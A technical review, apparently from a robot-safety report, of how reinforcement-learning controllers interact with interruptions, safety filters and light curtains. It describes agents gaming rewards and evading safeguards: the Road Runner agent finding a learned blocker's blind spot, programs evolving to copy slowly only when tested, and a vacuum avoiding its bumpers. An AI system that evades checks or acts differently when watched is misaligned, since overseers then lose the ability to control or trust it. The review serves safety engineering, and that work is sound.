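Exploration is also a safety problem when the stop works every time. If a path always breaks a beam, the learner never finds out what carrying on would have earned, and the entry in its table stays at whatever it was to begin with. Orseau and Armstrong get round this by letting the agent disregard some interruptions, fewer and fewer as training continues. One schedule that satisfies their proof applies an interruption at step t with probability

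1 − c / log t

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1, the agent still disregards about one interruption in 14 after a million steps, and one in 18 after a hundred million. Nobody could accept that from a light curtain with people nearby. In a simulation it does no harm, so the method suits training that finishes before the robot reaches the factory.

Most modern controllers are neural networks, which don't store a separate number for each state. An adjustment made for one situation changes the output in others, so the convergence proofs no longer apply. Leike and colleagues ran two deep learning algorithms on their whole set of grids, which tests several kinds of safety problem, and neither performed satisfactorily. Deep networks can also learn to get around a safeguard. For example, an agent trained on the video game Road Runner got around a learned filter on its actions.

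Many robot controllers come from policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made indifferent to interruptions. Langlois and Everitt tried an early one, REINFORCE, on a small problem with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Q-learning ignored this and always chose the first action, averaging −0.46, while the evolution strategy exploited it and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the first two actions and averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored the changes nor profited from them. The theory does not yet explain this behaviour.

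Engineers sometimes create this incentive deliberately. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found that training on simulated tasks with a pendulum and a small drone improved when they subtracted reward each time a safety check replaced an unsafe action. This may do little harm where engineers have proved that the check lets nothing unsafe through. A light curtain has no such proof, and penalising every stop gives the controller more to gain from any gap around it.

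Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show what can go wrong when avoiding stops is the only objective. In one of their simulations, a supervisor stopped a spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A neural network trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Pronovost and colleagues explain that a stop rules out one behaviour without indicating the right one, so many policies, including useless ones, can avoid stops equally well. Similarly, a robot can avoid a curtain stop by keeping clear of the beams, leaving the castings on the conveyor, or blocking the sensor.

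Their remedy is to penalise the new policy for straying from an earlier one that could already partly do the task. With this penalty, the spacecraft landed. The penalty should also discourage odd tricks that the earlier policy almost never used, but it doesn't guarantee that they won't appear. In some of their tests, the new policy completed the task in ways that neither the earlier policy nor the simulated expert had shown.

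Freezing the policy before it goes into service removes much of the difficulty. If the arm trained in a simulation without a light curtain, it never lost reward by being stopped, and a frozen policy cannot learn from later stops. Orseau and Armstrong accept this solution for a fixed task but think the real problem is agents that keep learning. The protection lasts only until the company retrains the arm on data from the factory floor, because that data includes the stops.

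A frozen policy can still behave badly after a stop. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone controlled by a network that carries a memory from one moment to the next. When a pilot or a collision-avoidance system temporarily took over, the memory kept updating on manoeuvres the network had not commanded, and the risk of collision rose after the network regained control. The best of three redesigned networks, which received a signal that an override had occurred, had 74 percent fewer of these collisions than the standard network.

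Conrad and colleagues' training method may also leave the policy with an incentive to avoid overrides. It gives the policy no direct credit or blame for overridden steps, but the part of the system that estimates future reward still learns from them. Actions that lead up to an override could therefore lose value, much as they do in empirical Sarsa. The researchers did not test whether their drones learned to avoid overrides.

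An arm with this kind of memory could have the same trouble when a worker presses reset, especially if somebody moved a casting during the stop. Integrators should test how such an arm restarts as well as how it stops.

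## Experiments in which learning agents got round a safeguard

In theory, a learner will use a gap in a safeguard if doing so raises its reward and it trains long enough to find the gap. Researchers have recorded dozens of learning systems that earned reward in ways nobody intended, though few of those systems had a safeguard to get past. This is usually called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Some cases come from controlled experiments, but one of the best known comes from a single social media post.

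### Reward without the task

Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran the learning algorithm Sarsa on a small Lego robot. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of similar cases, the robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned reward for staying on a marked track. It learned to move backwards along a straight part of the track by alternating left and right turns, so it could keep collecting reward without going round the curve.

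The robot had no reverse command, but it combined two permitted commands into a movement that was not among them. An integrator who tries to make an arm safe by restricting its commands could meet the same problem. The list credits Vamplew for the description, so the account is first-hand, and it concerns a physical robot, but it is one sentence long and includes no measurements.

In another case, people judged a simulated robot hand from camera pictures, and a reward model learned from their judgements. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but Krakovna and colleagues report that it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The camera did not show depth well enough for the judges to notice the gap. Krakovna and colleagues credit the case to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and reproduce the animation, so it is well documented,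 though only in simulation. An arm could similarly block a safety camera's view of a person by holding a casting in front of the camera. But the judges in the experiment could only award points and could not stop the hand.

### Exploits in newer robot training

Many engineers now fine-tune robots with a visual reward model, a network that uses camera images to score how well a robot carried out an instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what a policy learns from such a model. The robot had three places it could pull and had to open the middle drawer. A common mistake was to open the upper drawer instead. They fine-tuned the same starting policy in simulation, either on the scores of a reward model called Robometer or on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. Then they ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of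 the table.

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuned on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Fine-tuned on a repaired Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Judged by the success rate alone, Robometer looked good. It also seemed accurate. Given one success and one failure from the starting policy in simulation, it scored the success higher about 85 percent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that fell to 54 percent, barely better than chance.

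The mechanism is simple. In the ideal case, this kind of training changes the frequency of each outcome according to

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(r/β)

where r is the outcome's score and β is a constant that limits how far the policy may move from where it started. In simulation, the starting policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent and failed in some other way in the rest. Suppose, to use invented scores, that Robometer gives 0.6 to a success, 0.6 to a wrong drawer and 0.1 to any other failure, and that β is 0.5. Successes then rise to about 30 percent and wrong drawers to about 25 percent, both at the expense of the other failures. The wrong drawer does not have to score higher than the right one. It only has to score higher than the clumsy failures it replaces.

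Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by rescoring each attempt on images in which every object the instruction did not name was back in its starting place, so that moving the wrong drawer no longer counted as progress. They also used the formula to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of cubes would go wrong in a stacking task. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The study included repeated training runs, a control reward and a physical robot, and it is the best evidence that current robot training exploits flaws in a reward. That reward was not a safeguard, but a company could make one system serve as both if it used a learned camera monitor to detect people and also penalised the policy for the monitor's alarms. Training would then favour whatever dangerous movements the monitor scored as safe, and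 the monitor's overall accuracy might not reveal the problem.

Training can also exploit the tests that engineers use to decide whether a policy is ready. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid to lift one leg. The training software made the exercise harder whenever the average error, taken over the joints and the length of the movement, was below 0.25 radians. The policy kept both feet on the floor. Its hip missed the target by 1.03 radians, or 59 degrees, but if one joint in ten misses by that much for three tenths of the time, it adds only

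1.03 × 0.3 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians

to the average. The software raised the difficulty seven times and never refused.

In another run, the humanoid held its waist against the joint's 45-degree limit on every step because nothing in the reward discouraged it. Its logged reward and fall rate looked better than those of the corrected policy. The limit worked, but it would have been wrong to assume that the robot would rarely reach it.

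ISO 13855 avoids the averaging mistake by requiring installers to use the longest of ten stopping times. Bora's push test suggests that the ten measurements could still mislead an installer if they were all taken at the same point in an arm's cycle. When the simulator pushed every robot at the same moment in its stride, 88 percent fell after a gentle sideways push and only 50 percent after one four times as fast. Adding more robots would not have helped, because they would all have been at the same point in the stride too. Once Bora varied the timing, harder pushes caused more falls. These results come from one researcher, one robot design and one simulator, so they illustrate what can go wrong but not how often it does.

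Some engineers train policies in a learned simulator, a network that uses recordings to predict what a robot will do next. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined simulators built from 10,000 rows of data on a four-legged robot, none of which recorded a fall. In the simplest of these simulators, policies fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes. When actual physics replaced the network's predictions, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. Reinforcement learning had moved the policies into situations where the simulator's errors made them look better than they were. Similarly, a simulator learned from a month of trouble-free stacking would have no examples of dropped castings, and a policy trained in it could come to rely on a grip that drops them.

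### Avoiding a sensor or a check

The story people most often tell about a robot and its safety sensor is about a Roomba, a household vacuum cleaner. Its owner, who posts online as Custard Smingleigh, connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised each collision the bumpers detected. By the owner's account, the robot started driving backwards because it had no bumpers on its rear. *Specification Gaming Examples* traces the story to a single tweet, which reached the list through a Tumblr blog. The quoted post includes no code, training times or record of the robot's runs, so the story is an anecdote rather than an experimental result.

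The behaviour is still plausible. Suppose the Roomba earns one point for each second of driving, loses five for each bump it registers and hits the furniture every ten seconds. Driving forwards then earns an average of half a point a second. Driving backwards earns a full point a second, even with just as many collisions, because there is no bumper at the back to register them. If the story is true, it is an example of a robot acting where its safeguard does not detect collisions. The robot needed a rear bumper. Wiring the front bumpers directly to the motors would not have helped, because it no longer touched anything with them.

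The same list has two cases that involve something closer to a restraint or an inspection. It takes both from a 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues, so the accounts are second-hand, but they refer to published papers. In one, researchers disabled the gripper of a robot arm, and an evolutionary search found a way to hit a box so that the blow forced the gripper open. The researchers had presumably blocked the command to open but left the fingers free to move. An engineer who disables part of a machine in software should therefore check whether a push or a knock can still move it.

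The other case involved self-copying computer programs. A researcher wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so after each mutation he tested the new version in a separate environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The programs evolved to copy slowly in the test and quickly outside it. He then randomised the test's inputs so that the programs could not easily recognise it, and they evolved to use their faster method only some of the time. A program that uses the faster method half the time has an even chance of passing the test, and if it passes, it can copy quickly without being tested again until it next mutates.

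This check was separate from the programs and worked as the researcher had designed it, but it tested their behaviour only once. A retrained robot that passes an acceptance test in the morning could likewise go unchecked for the rest of the day, whereas a light curtain checks the space between its posts all day.

### A learned blocker in a video game

The closest documented case to a defeated interlock comes from an Atari game. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues put a safeguard between an agent and the game so that the agent could learn by trial and error without ever causing a catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play at reduced speed and blocked any proposed action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to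 imitate the person's decisions. They adjusted it to accept false alarms so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs from a coyote. The researchers defined losing a life on the first level as a catastrophe. But if the agent died at the right moment, it repeated part of that level, where it scored more than it could on the second. The agent received a penalty for deaths that the Blocker recognised but could gain points from those it missed, so training rewarded the agent for finding the Blocker's mistakes.

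The agent rarely died early in training, but after about 16 million frames its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no safeguard. Videos showed it moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker misjudged this position because it looked unlike those in its training data. They spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and then retrained it.

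| Safeguard | Deaths per frame | Average interval between deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| First Blocker | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

The figure for the first Blocker is an average, so it understates how badly the Blocker was doing by the end. The repair cut the death rate by a factor of 20, a large improvement for 20 minutes' work, but at the new rate the agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames. It is also unclear whether the repair removed the weakness or only the trick the agent had found. In preliminary tests, an even earlier Blocker had failed against different tricks.

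The failure is well sourced, since Saunders and colleagues reported it themselves and published the death rates, videos, code and details of the networks. Its timing may matter most to anyone who tests safeguards, because a trial that ended after ten million frames would have missed the exploit and made the Blocker look much better than it was.

The same method worked in Pong, where the forbidden outcome was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. About 120 examples of that mistake were enough to train a Blocker that stopped every attempt. It also stopped agents of other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker had to recognise only one position in Pong, compared with many different ways to die in Road Runner. That suggests a learned safeguard can withstand a learning agent when the hazard is simple enough,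 but an engineer could usually guard against such a hazard with a handwritten rule or a switch.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. The agents never stopped causing them completely, even when the penalty was larger than anything they could gain. In Pong, this happened because the network kept forgetting to avoid them. As it went on learning, the probability that it would choose a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers froze the network and made it always take its preferred action, the attempts stopped. With learning still on, the agent attempted a catastrophe in about one episode in a hundred. A company that continuously retrains a robot arm should therefore not expect a penalty for dangerous movements to replace a device that stops them.

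Good behaviour also made the safeguard harder to train. In Space Invaders, the agent was not supposed to shoot its own defensive barriers. Once a person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the others, so the person had nothing to label there. The researchers estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours, and they solved the problem by starting some games with the agent in other positions. They express the labour required as

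C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four and a half hours. If the agent already avoided catastrophes so well that ρ was 100,000, the same formula would give 110 days. A well-trained factory robot would provide few examples of danger, and the examples that matter most involve people getting hurt.

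### From the blocker to a light curtain

A light curtain only has to detect a broken beam, which is easier than judging whether a scene looks dangerous, as the Blocker must. A curtain that is working properly detects an arm that breaks a beam, whatever angle the arm approaches from. In this respect the curtain is closer to the Pong experiment, so the failure in Road Runner is weak evidence against it.

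The Road Runner agent found an unguarded region along the top of the screen. An arm in the castings cell could likewise find one above the light curtain's top beam or beside its muting sensors, and could use either without causing the curtain to make a detection error.

Many of these agents exploited errors in a simulator or a game, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a designer's false assumption, which can just as easily be about the real world. Their example is a traffic system whose designers assume that the road network's software has no security flaws. The assumption that only a correctly placed pallet will ever touch the muting sensors is of the same kind. Still, a bug that lets a simulated robot slide along the floor on tangled legs would not help a real one, so the number of exploits found in simulation is a poor guide to the number in a physical cell.

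A contactor differs more fundamentally from the Blocker in that it does not have to choose a replacement action. It cuts the power, which is nearly always safe for an arm that is bolted to the floor and has a secure grip on its load. Road Runner always required some action, so Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker never to reject the action it scored as least dangerous. If every available action was deadly, the Blocker still let one through. Software that substitutes a safer command for a dangerous one is more like the Blocker, and relying on it requires evidence that a safe command exists and that the software can find it.

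The repaired Blocker still failed once in every 10,000 decisions. In a robot making ten decisions a second, that would be 3.6 failures an hour, whereas a safety function at performance level d may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours. The first figure counts a network's misjudgements under pressure from a learner and the second counts random hardware faults, so they aren't directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to rule out a filter like this as the only protection for a person. The repair method would also be unacceptable, because the researchers learned what to fix by letting the agent die.

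In most of these experiments, the safeguard was part of the agent's reward, and in the Atari games it was another trained network. None of the agents faced a safety-rated light curtain or a pair of contactors. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn to find and exploit gaps in a safeguard through ordinary training, but they don't measure how often a robot in a guarded cell would do so.

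Engineers could begin to measure that rate without endangering anyone. They could build the curtain, the muting sensors and the safety controller's logic into the training simulator, train several learners well past the point where performance levels off, and record every time the arm moves when the curtain should have stopped it. They should score these events from the simulator's record of where the arm and any simulated people are, as Luo and colleagues did with the drawers, because a score based on the curtain's signal would miss whatever the curtain missed.

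## Safety filters: proofs and tests

The Road Runner safeguard learned to recognise danger from labelled examples, and the agent found positions that the examples did not cover. Engineers who have a good model of how a robot moves can instead calculate which commands are safe. A safety filter is software between the learned controller and the motors that makes this calculation, passes safe commands and replaces the rest. Unlike a light curtain that opens the contactors, a filter usually lets the robot keep working. Researchers have proved strong results about filters, but the proofs rest on conditions that real filters only partly meet.

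### States from which the robot can still stop

Suppose the arm in the castings cell is moving its tool straight towards a boundary it must not cross, and can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, it needs 0.125 metres to stop. If the tool is 0.1 metres from the boundary at that speed, no command can stop it in time, even though it has not yet crossed.

A filter therefore has to keep the robot within a smaller set of states, from which some command can always keep it safe. In this example, the safe set contains every state in which

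h = x − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

where x is the distance to the boundary, v the speed towards it and a the hardest possible braking. The value h is the distance the tool would have to spare if it braked fully now.

The Simplex design, which goes back at least to a 1996 report from Carnegie Mellon University, switches between two controllers:

- command = the policy's command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set
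- command = the backup controller's command, otherwise

Suppose the filter checks the policy's command every 0.02 seconds, the tool is 0.15 metres from the boundary, and the policy commands a constant speed of 1 metre per second. One more step takes the tool to 0.13 metres, where it can still stop in time, so the filter passes the command. The next step would take it to 0.11 metres, which is too close to stop in time, so the filter rejects the command. The backup controller brakes fully instead, and the tool stops 5 millimetres short of the boundary.

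A barrier condition makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. It limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

As h approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may fall, so h never becomes negative. The constant γ determines how late the filter steps in. The filter then looks for the smallest correction, which is the command u that solves

minimise |u − u_policy| subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

In the braking example, the condition requires a deceleration of at least a × (1 − γh/v). The table compares the two designs for a policy that never brakes, where γ is 10 per second and the tool is moving at 1 metre per second at each distance.

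| Distance to the boundary, m | Distance to spare (h), m | Simplex braking, m/s² | Barrier braking, m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.175 | 0.050 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.150 | 0.025 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.130 | 0.005 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

An engineer can write the safe set as a formula for this simple motion. For a more complicated robot, the filter can instead simulate the backup controller at every step and check that it would keep the robot safe, but this takes more computing.

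Shielding is a related method for tasks with a finite list of states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines an action's risk as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. A shield blocks actions above a chosen risk, either by removing them from the agent's options or by replacing them after the agent has chosen. The threshold applies to each action, so it doesn't cap the total risk. An agent that took an independent 1 percent risk at each of 100 decisions would have a 63 percent chance of an accident. The paper's software also needs a model that lists every state, which limits it to small problems such as the paper's grid worlds. A six-joint arm has far too many states.

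### 880 agents with the filter on and off

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) was an early large study of how training behind a filter affects a learner. The team, which included researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, trained 880 simulated agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced a speed limit that tightened as the craft approached.

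Half the set-ups used PPO, an algorithm that learns from the actions of its current policy, and half used SAC, which can also learn from older data. In docking, the researchers tried two versions each of the Simplex and barrier filters, one with the safe set written as a formula and one with it found by simulation. They then tested each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. An agent depended on the filter if it became much less safe or successful with the filter off.

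These are the success rates of the PPO agents in two-dimensional docking. Some agents lost 0.001 points of reward at each step where the filter intervened.

| Filter | No penalty, filter on | No penalty, filter off | Penalty, filter on | Penalty, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, formula | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| Simplex, simulation | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| Barrier, formula | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
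| Barrier, simulation | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that training with a filter always risks making agents dependent on it, that the random seed determines which agents become dependent, and that a penalty makes dependence less likely. They found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC, but the SAC agents seldom managed to dock at all, so that comparison is not very informative.

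Success rates alone also understate the problem. The unpenalised agents in the top row docked almost as often without the filter as with it, but without it they broke a speed limit on about 155 of an average 230 steps. The penalised agents did so on about one step in 565.

The filter could also cause failures. In three-dimensional docking, one group of agents trained without a filter and lost reward for breaking the limits. These agents docked 80 percent of the time without a filter, but only 3 percent of the time with the simulation-based barrier filter, because it intervened at every step. Across the study, training without a filter and penalising violations was consistently among the best methods. It is an option only where violations during training do no harm, as in a simulation.

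### What a perfect filter guarantees

A policy's dependence on its filter matters less if the filter is never removed. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that, in that case, training behind a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run. From any state in the largest possible safe set, a perfect filter keeps the robot in the set whatever the policy proposes, and it leaves every safe command unchanged.

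The theorem has three parts. First, the robot stays safe throughout training. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges with the filter in place. Third, the best policy learned with the filter earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe, provided the robot keeps using the same filter after training.

Suppose that in some state the robot has three commands, worth 10, 8 and 5 points, and only the 10-point command is unsafe. A perfect filter replaces the unsafe command with one of the safe ones and passes the safe ones unchanged. The learner can therefore execute only the two safe commands, and the best it can get is 8 points. The same holds in every state, so the filtered task has the same best values as the task restricted to safe commands. A filter that is too cautious might also block the 8-point command and leave the learner with 5. A filter with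 a gap might let the 10-point command through, and training would then favour that unsafe command.

A "perfect" filter must exclude failure for every possible outcome of a command, including very unlikely ones. Training must also start inside the safe set, and neither the robot's physics nor the filter may change over time. Worn brakes or a second casting in the gripper would violate these conditions. So would an arm that can mute the filter's sensor, because the filter could no longer guarantee a safe command.

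Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two versions of a learned filter. One version simulated an emergency manoeuvre before allowing each command, to check that the car could come to rest. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and had some violations, though fewer than two standard training methods without a filter. Policies trained with either version earned at least as much reward as those methods.

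The first version could give a guarantee because a stationary car is safe, much as a robot arm bolted to the floor is usually safe without power. Its predictions presumably came from the same simulator used to test it, and no real robot has that advantage.

### Competing robots and states with no safe command

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) extends the proof to two competing robots. If both train with perfect safety filters until neither can gain by changing its policy, then as long as their policies still run through those filters, neither can gain by switching to any other safe policy. The theorem doesn't cover an opponent that uses an unsafe policy.

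They tested the method on four-legged robots that try to cross each other's goal line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They compared the method with four other training methods, each with and without the same filter added after training. In simulation, the policy trained with the filter in place won 76.5 percent of its games and stayed safe in 90 percent. Adding the filter to the other policies raised their safety rates by up to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7 points.

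In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding a filter after training cut one baseline's win rate from 68 to 46 percent and made it no safer. That is good evidence that a policy needs to train with the filter it will use.

These tests are weaker evidence that the filter is safe enough to use near people. Against a human opponent, a real robot using the new method stayed safe in eight of ten rounds as attacker and nine of ten as defender. The best of the four unfiltered policies stayed safe in six rounds as attacker. Another stayed safe in all ten rounds as defender, but only because it failed to challenge the human. The tests were demanding because the opponent was trying to outmanoeuvre the robot, but a factory could not accept one failure in every five or ten encounters.

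Wu and colleagues' filter was a learned approximation, like the neural-network version on the car. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid with another learned filter, and write in *FAITH* that the perfect-filter result is "not a guarantee for the deployed controller". In states where every command leads to harm, a hard rule such as the barrier condition has no solution, so their filter looks for the command with the least predicted harm. When a strong push meant the humanoid could not both stay upright and keep clear of a person's space, it fell away from that space.

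In simulation, the humanoid with the filter avoided the protected space in 99.95 percent of walking trials, but in only 85 percent of trials that began with a push. Without the filter, it avoided the space in 22 percent of the push trials. These figures measure only whether the robot entered the protected space, not how hard it would have hit anybody.

### ISO 10218 limits as a barrier condition

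The filters above mostly enforce limits that researchers chose for an experiment. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, instead started from the standard's method for keeping a moving arm away from a person, speed and separation monitoring. Their barrier is

h = d_min − C

where d_min is the smallest distance the filter expects between person and robot if the robot starts an emergency stop now, and C is a minimum gap of 0.25 metres.

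They compared it with the conventional rule, which assumes the person keeps walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. Their arm took 0.15 seconds to react and braked at 2.5 metres per second squared. At a distance of 1 metre, the rule therefore lets the arm approach at up to about 0.56 metres per second. During the stop, the person covers 0.60 metres and the arm 0.15 metres, which leaves the required gap of 0.25 metres. At distances below 0.49 metres, the arm may not approach at all.

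Parma and colleagues replaced the assumed walking speed with the person's measured speed and acceleration. In simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, the arm completed 41 laps of its task under the conventional rule. With a filter that made the smallest correction, the arm completed 994 laps but swerved so much that it reached only 63 percent of its target points. With a version that slowed the arm along its path and limited swerving, it completed 789 laps and reached 93 percent of the points.

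The method increases output greatly, but its safety argument rests on very different assumptions. The filter predicts that the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop, and relies on the 0.25 metres to absorb any error. On the real arm, h sometimes became negative while the tool was still moving towards the person, because the person closed in faster than predicted and the arm could not reverse at once. The paper's conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is therefore too strong for the system tested. A larger C would help, but would lose some of the extra laps.

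The arm followed a fixed path and used no learned policy. The same condition could filter a learned policy's commands, because it depends on where the arm and the person are, not on how the controller chose the command.

### Whether a controller should learn about its overrides

Research on safety filters appears to contradict the advice on interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong, and later Langlois and Everitt, studied training methods that make a controller learn as if nothing overrode it, so that it has no reason to resist interruption. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig recommend filtering the controller's commands during training and subtracting reward for each correction, so that the controller learns to take the filter into account.

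They trained simulated drones to fly a figure of eight, for a maximum of 250 points:

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy with the best score could hardly fly without its filter. Heavier penalties removed most of that dependence, but all the policies still broke limits without the filter, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn against removing it. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports a humanoid that trained with a barrier filter and a matching reward, then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without the filter. A policy can evidently learn not to depend on its filter, but good behavior in trials doesn't provide the guarantee that a valid filter would.

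According to both lines of research, a controller that takes overrides into account will try to reduce them. They differ in what they let the controller do to achieve this. If the filter is perfect and the controller cannot alter it, the controller can reduce overrides only by proposing better commands, which is the desired result. If the filter has a gap, the controller can also learn to exploit it, as the Road Runner agent did. A controller that ignores overrides has no incentive to exploit a gap, but it will keep proposing commands that the filter has to correct. Repeated corrections can make the robot's motion jerky, which engineers call chattering.

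So the choice depends largely on whether the filter has gaps the controller can reach and whether the same filter stays in place after training. If there are no such gaps and the filter stays, training with it is better. If the controller could disable or evade the safeguard, training should not reduce the controller's reward when the safeguard stops it. Neither approach helps if exploiting a gap earns reward in itself, so the engineer has to close that gap.

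None of these studies directly tested whether a policy learns to exploit its filter's errors. Oh and colleagues came closest, using an imperfect filter, but they compared results after 100,000 to 150,000 steps. The Road Runner agent took about 16 million frames to find its exploit, so these runs may have been too short for a policy to learn one.

In the castings cell, the two pieces of advice can apply to different devices. A filter could keep the tool a few centimetres inside the light curtain, and the policy could train with that filter in place. Castings would then rarely clip the beams. The training software could treat the remaining curtain stops as interruptions, without penalizing the policy for them.

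How to do that depends on the algorithm. For Q-learning, the software should record the action the robot actually executed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends using the executed action to train the part of a controller that estimates future reward. But PPO changes how likely the policy is to choose the actions in its log, and it can go wrong if the policy never chose them. Hamilton and colleagues' PPO agents almost never docked when the log contained the filter's corrections.

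Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore say that PPO must log the proposed command. This makes the filter part of the robot's environment, one of two arrangements that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes. The policy then learns from the reward it loses to each override. An integrator who uses PPO needs another way to remove the penalty for a curtain stop, such as adding back the lost reward or training without the curtain.

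### The model, the sensors and the computer

A filter's calculation depends on an accurate model of the robot. If the arm picks up a second casting and can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 4, it needs 0.2 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. The Simplex filter in the braking example would still start braking only 0.13 metres from the boundary, and the tool would cross it by 7 centimetres.

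Designers can allow for such errors by assuming a worst case, but that may make the filter too cautious to be useful. For their flights with a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found outliers among the model's errors and set the filter's allowance at less than half the largest error. That may have been a sensible engineering choice, but a proof that assumes errors stay within the allowance does not cover the larger errors the researchers had measured.

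The filter also needs data on where people are. Wu and colleagues attached trackers to the robot and its human opponent, but a factory would have to rely on cameras or other sensors. If something hid a worker from these sensors, the filter would let through commands that are safe only when the robot's cell is empty. If the learned controller uses the same camera as the filter, one error can affect both.

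A filter also depends on the computer that runs it. Wu and colleagues ran the policy and the filter on the same small computer aboard the robot, so a crash could stop both. Parma and colleagues ran their filter in Python on a desktop processor. It missed its two-millisecond deadline in 0.0004 percent of cycles, or about seven times an hour, and each time the arm repeated its previous command. Repeating a command for two milliseconds is probably harmless, but a safety assessor would also want to know what the arm does if the program freezes for a second.

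None of these studies gives its filter a performance level. To get one, a designer would need failure rates for the sensors and the computer, and would have to show that the software meets the requirements for safety functions. Showing this would be especially hard for a filter that is itself a neural network, because nobody can check its outputs by reading the code.

Until a filter has a safety rating, the light curtain and contactors should stay in place and work without it. The integrator should also calculate the curtain's distance without relying on the filter, and measure the arm's stopping time with the filter switched off.

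## Tests of robots directed by trained models

A safety filter that calculates braking distances can keep an arm away from a person, but it cannot determine whether the arm's task is sensible. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of pouring from a kettle. The movement is the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. If a language model chooses what the robot does, engineers can train a rule against scalding children into the model, put it in software that checks the model's plans, or build what they can of it into separate hardware. Their choice largely determines how hard the rule is to bypass.

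### How a language model directs a robot

A language model can control a robot by setting the force at each joint, writing a program that does so, training a separate controller, or giving commands such as "walk forward" to a controller that is already trained. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements and found that how the model was connected to the robot mattered as much as which model was used. Balancing a four-legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second. The models tested could produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers had to pause the simulator while each model computed its next command.

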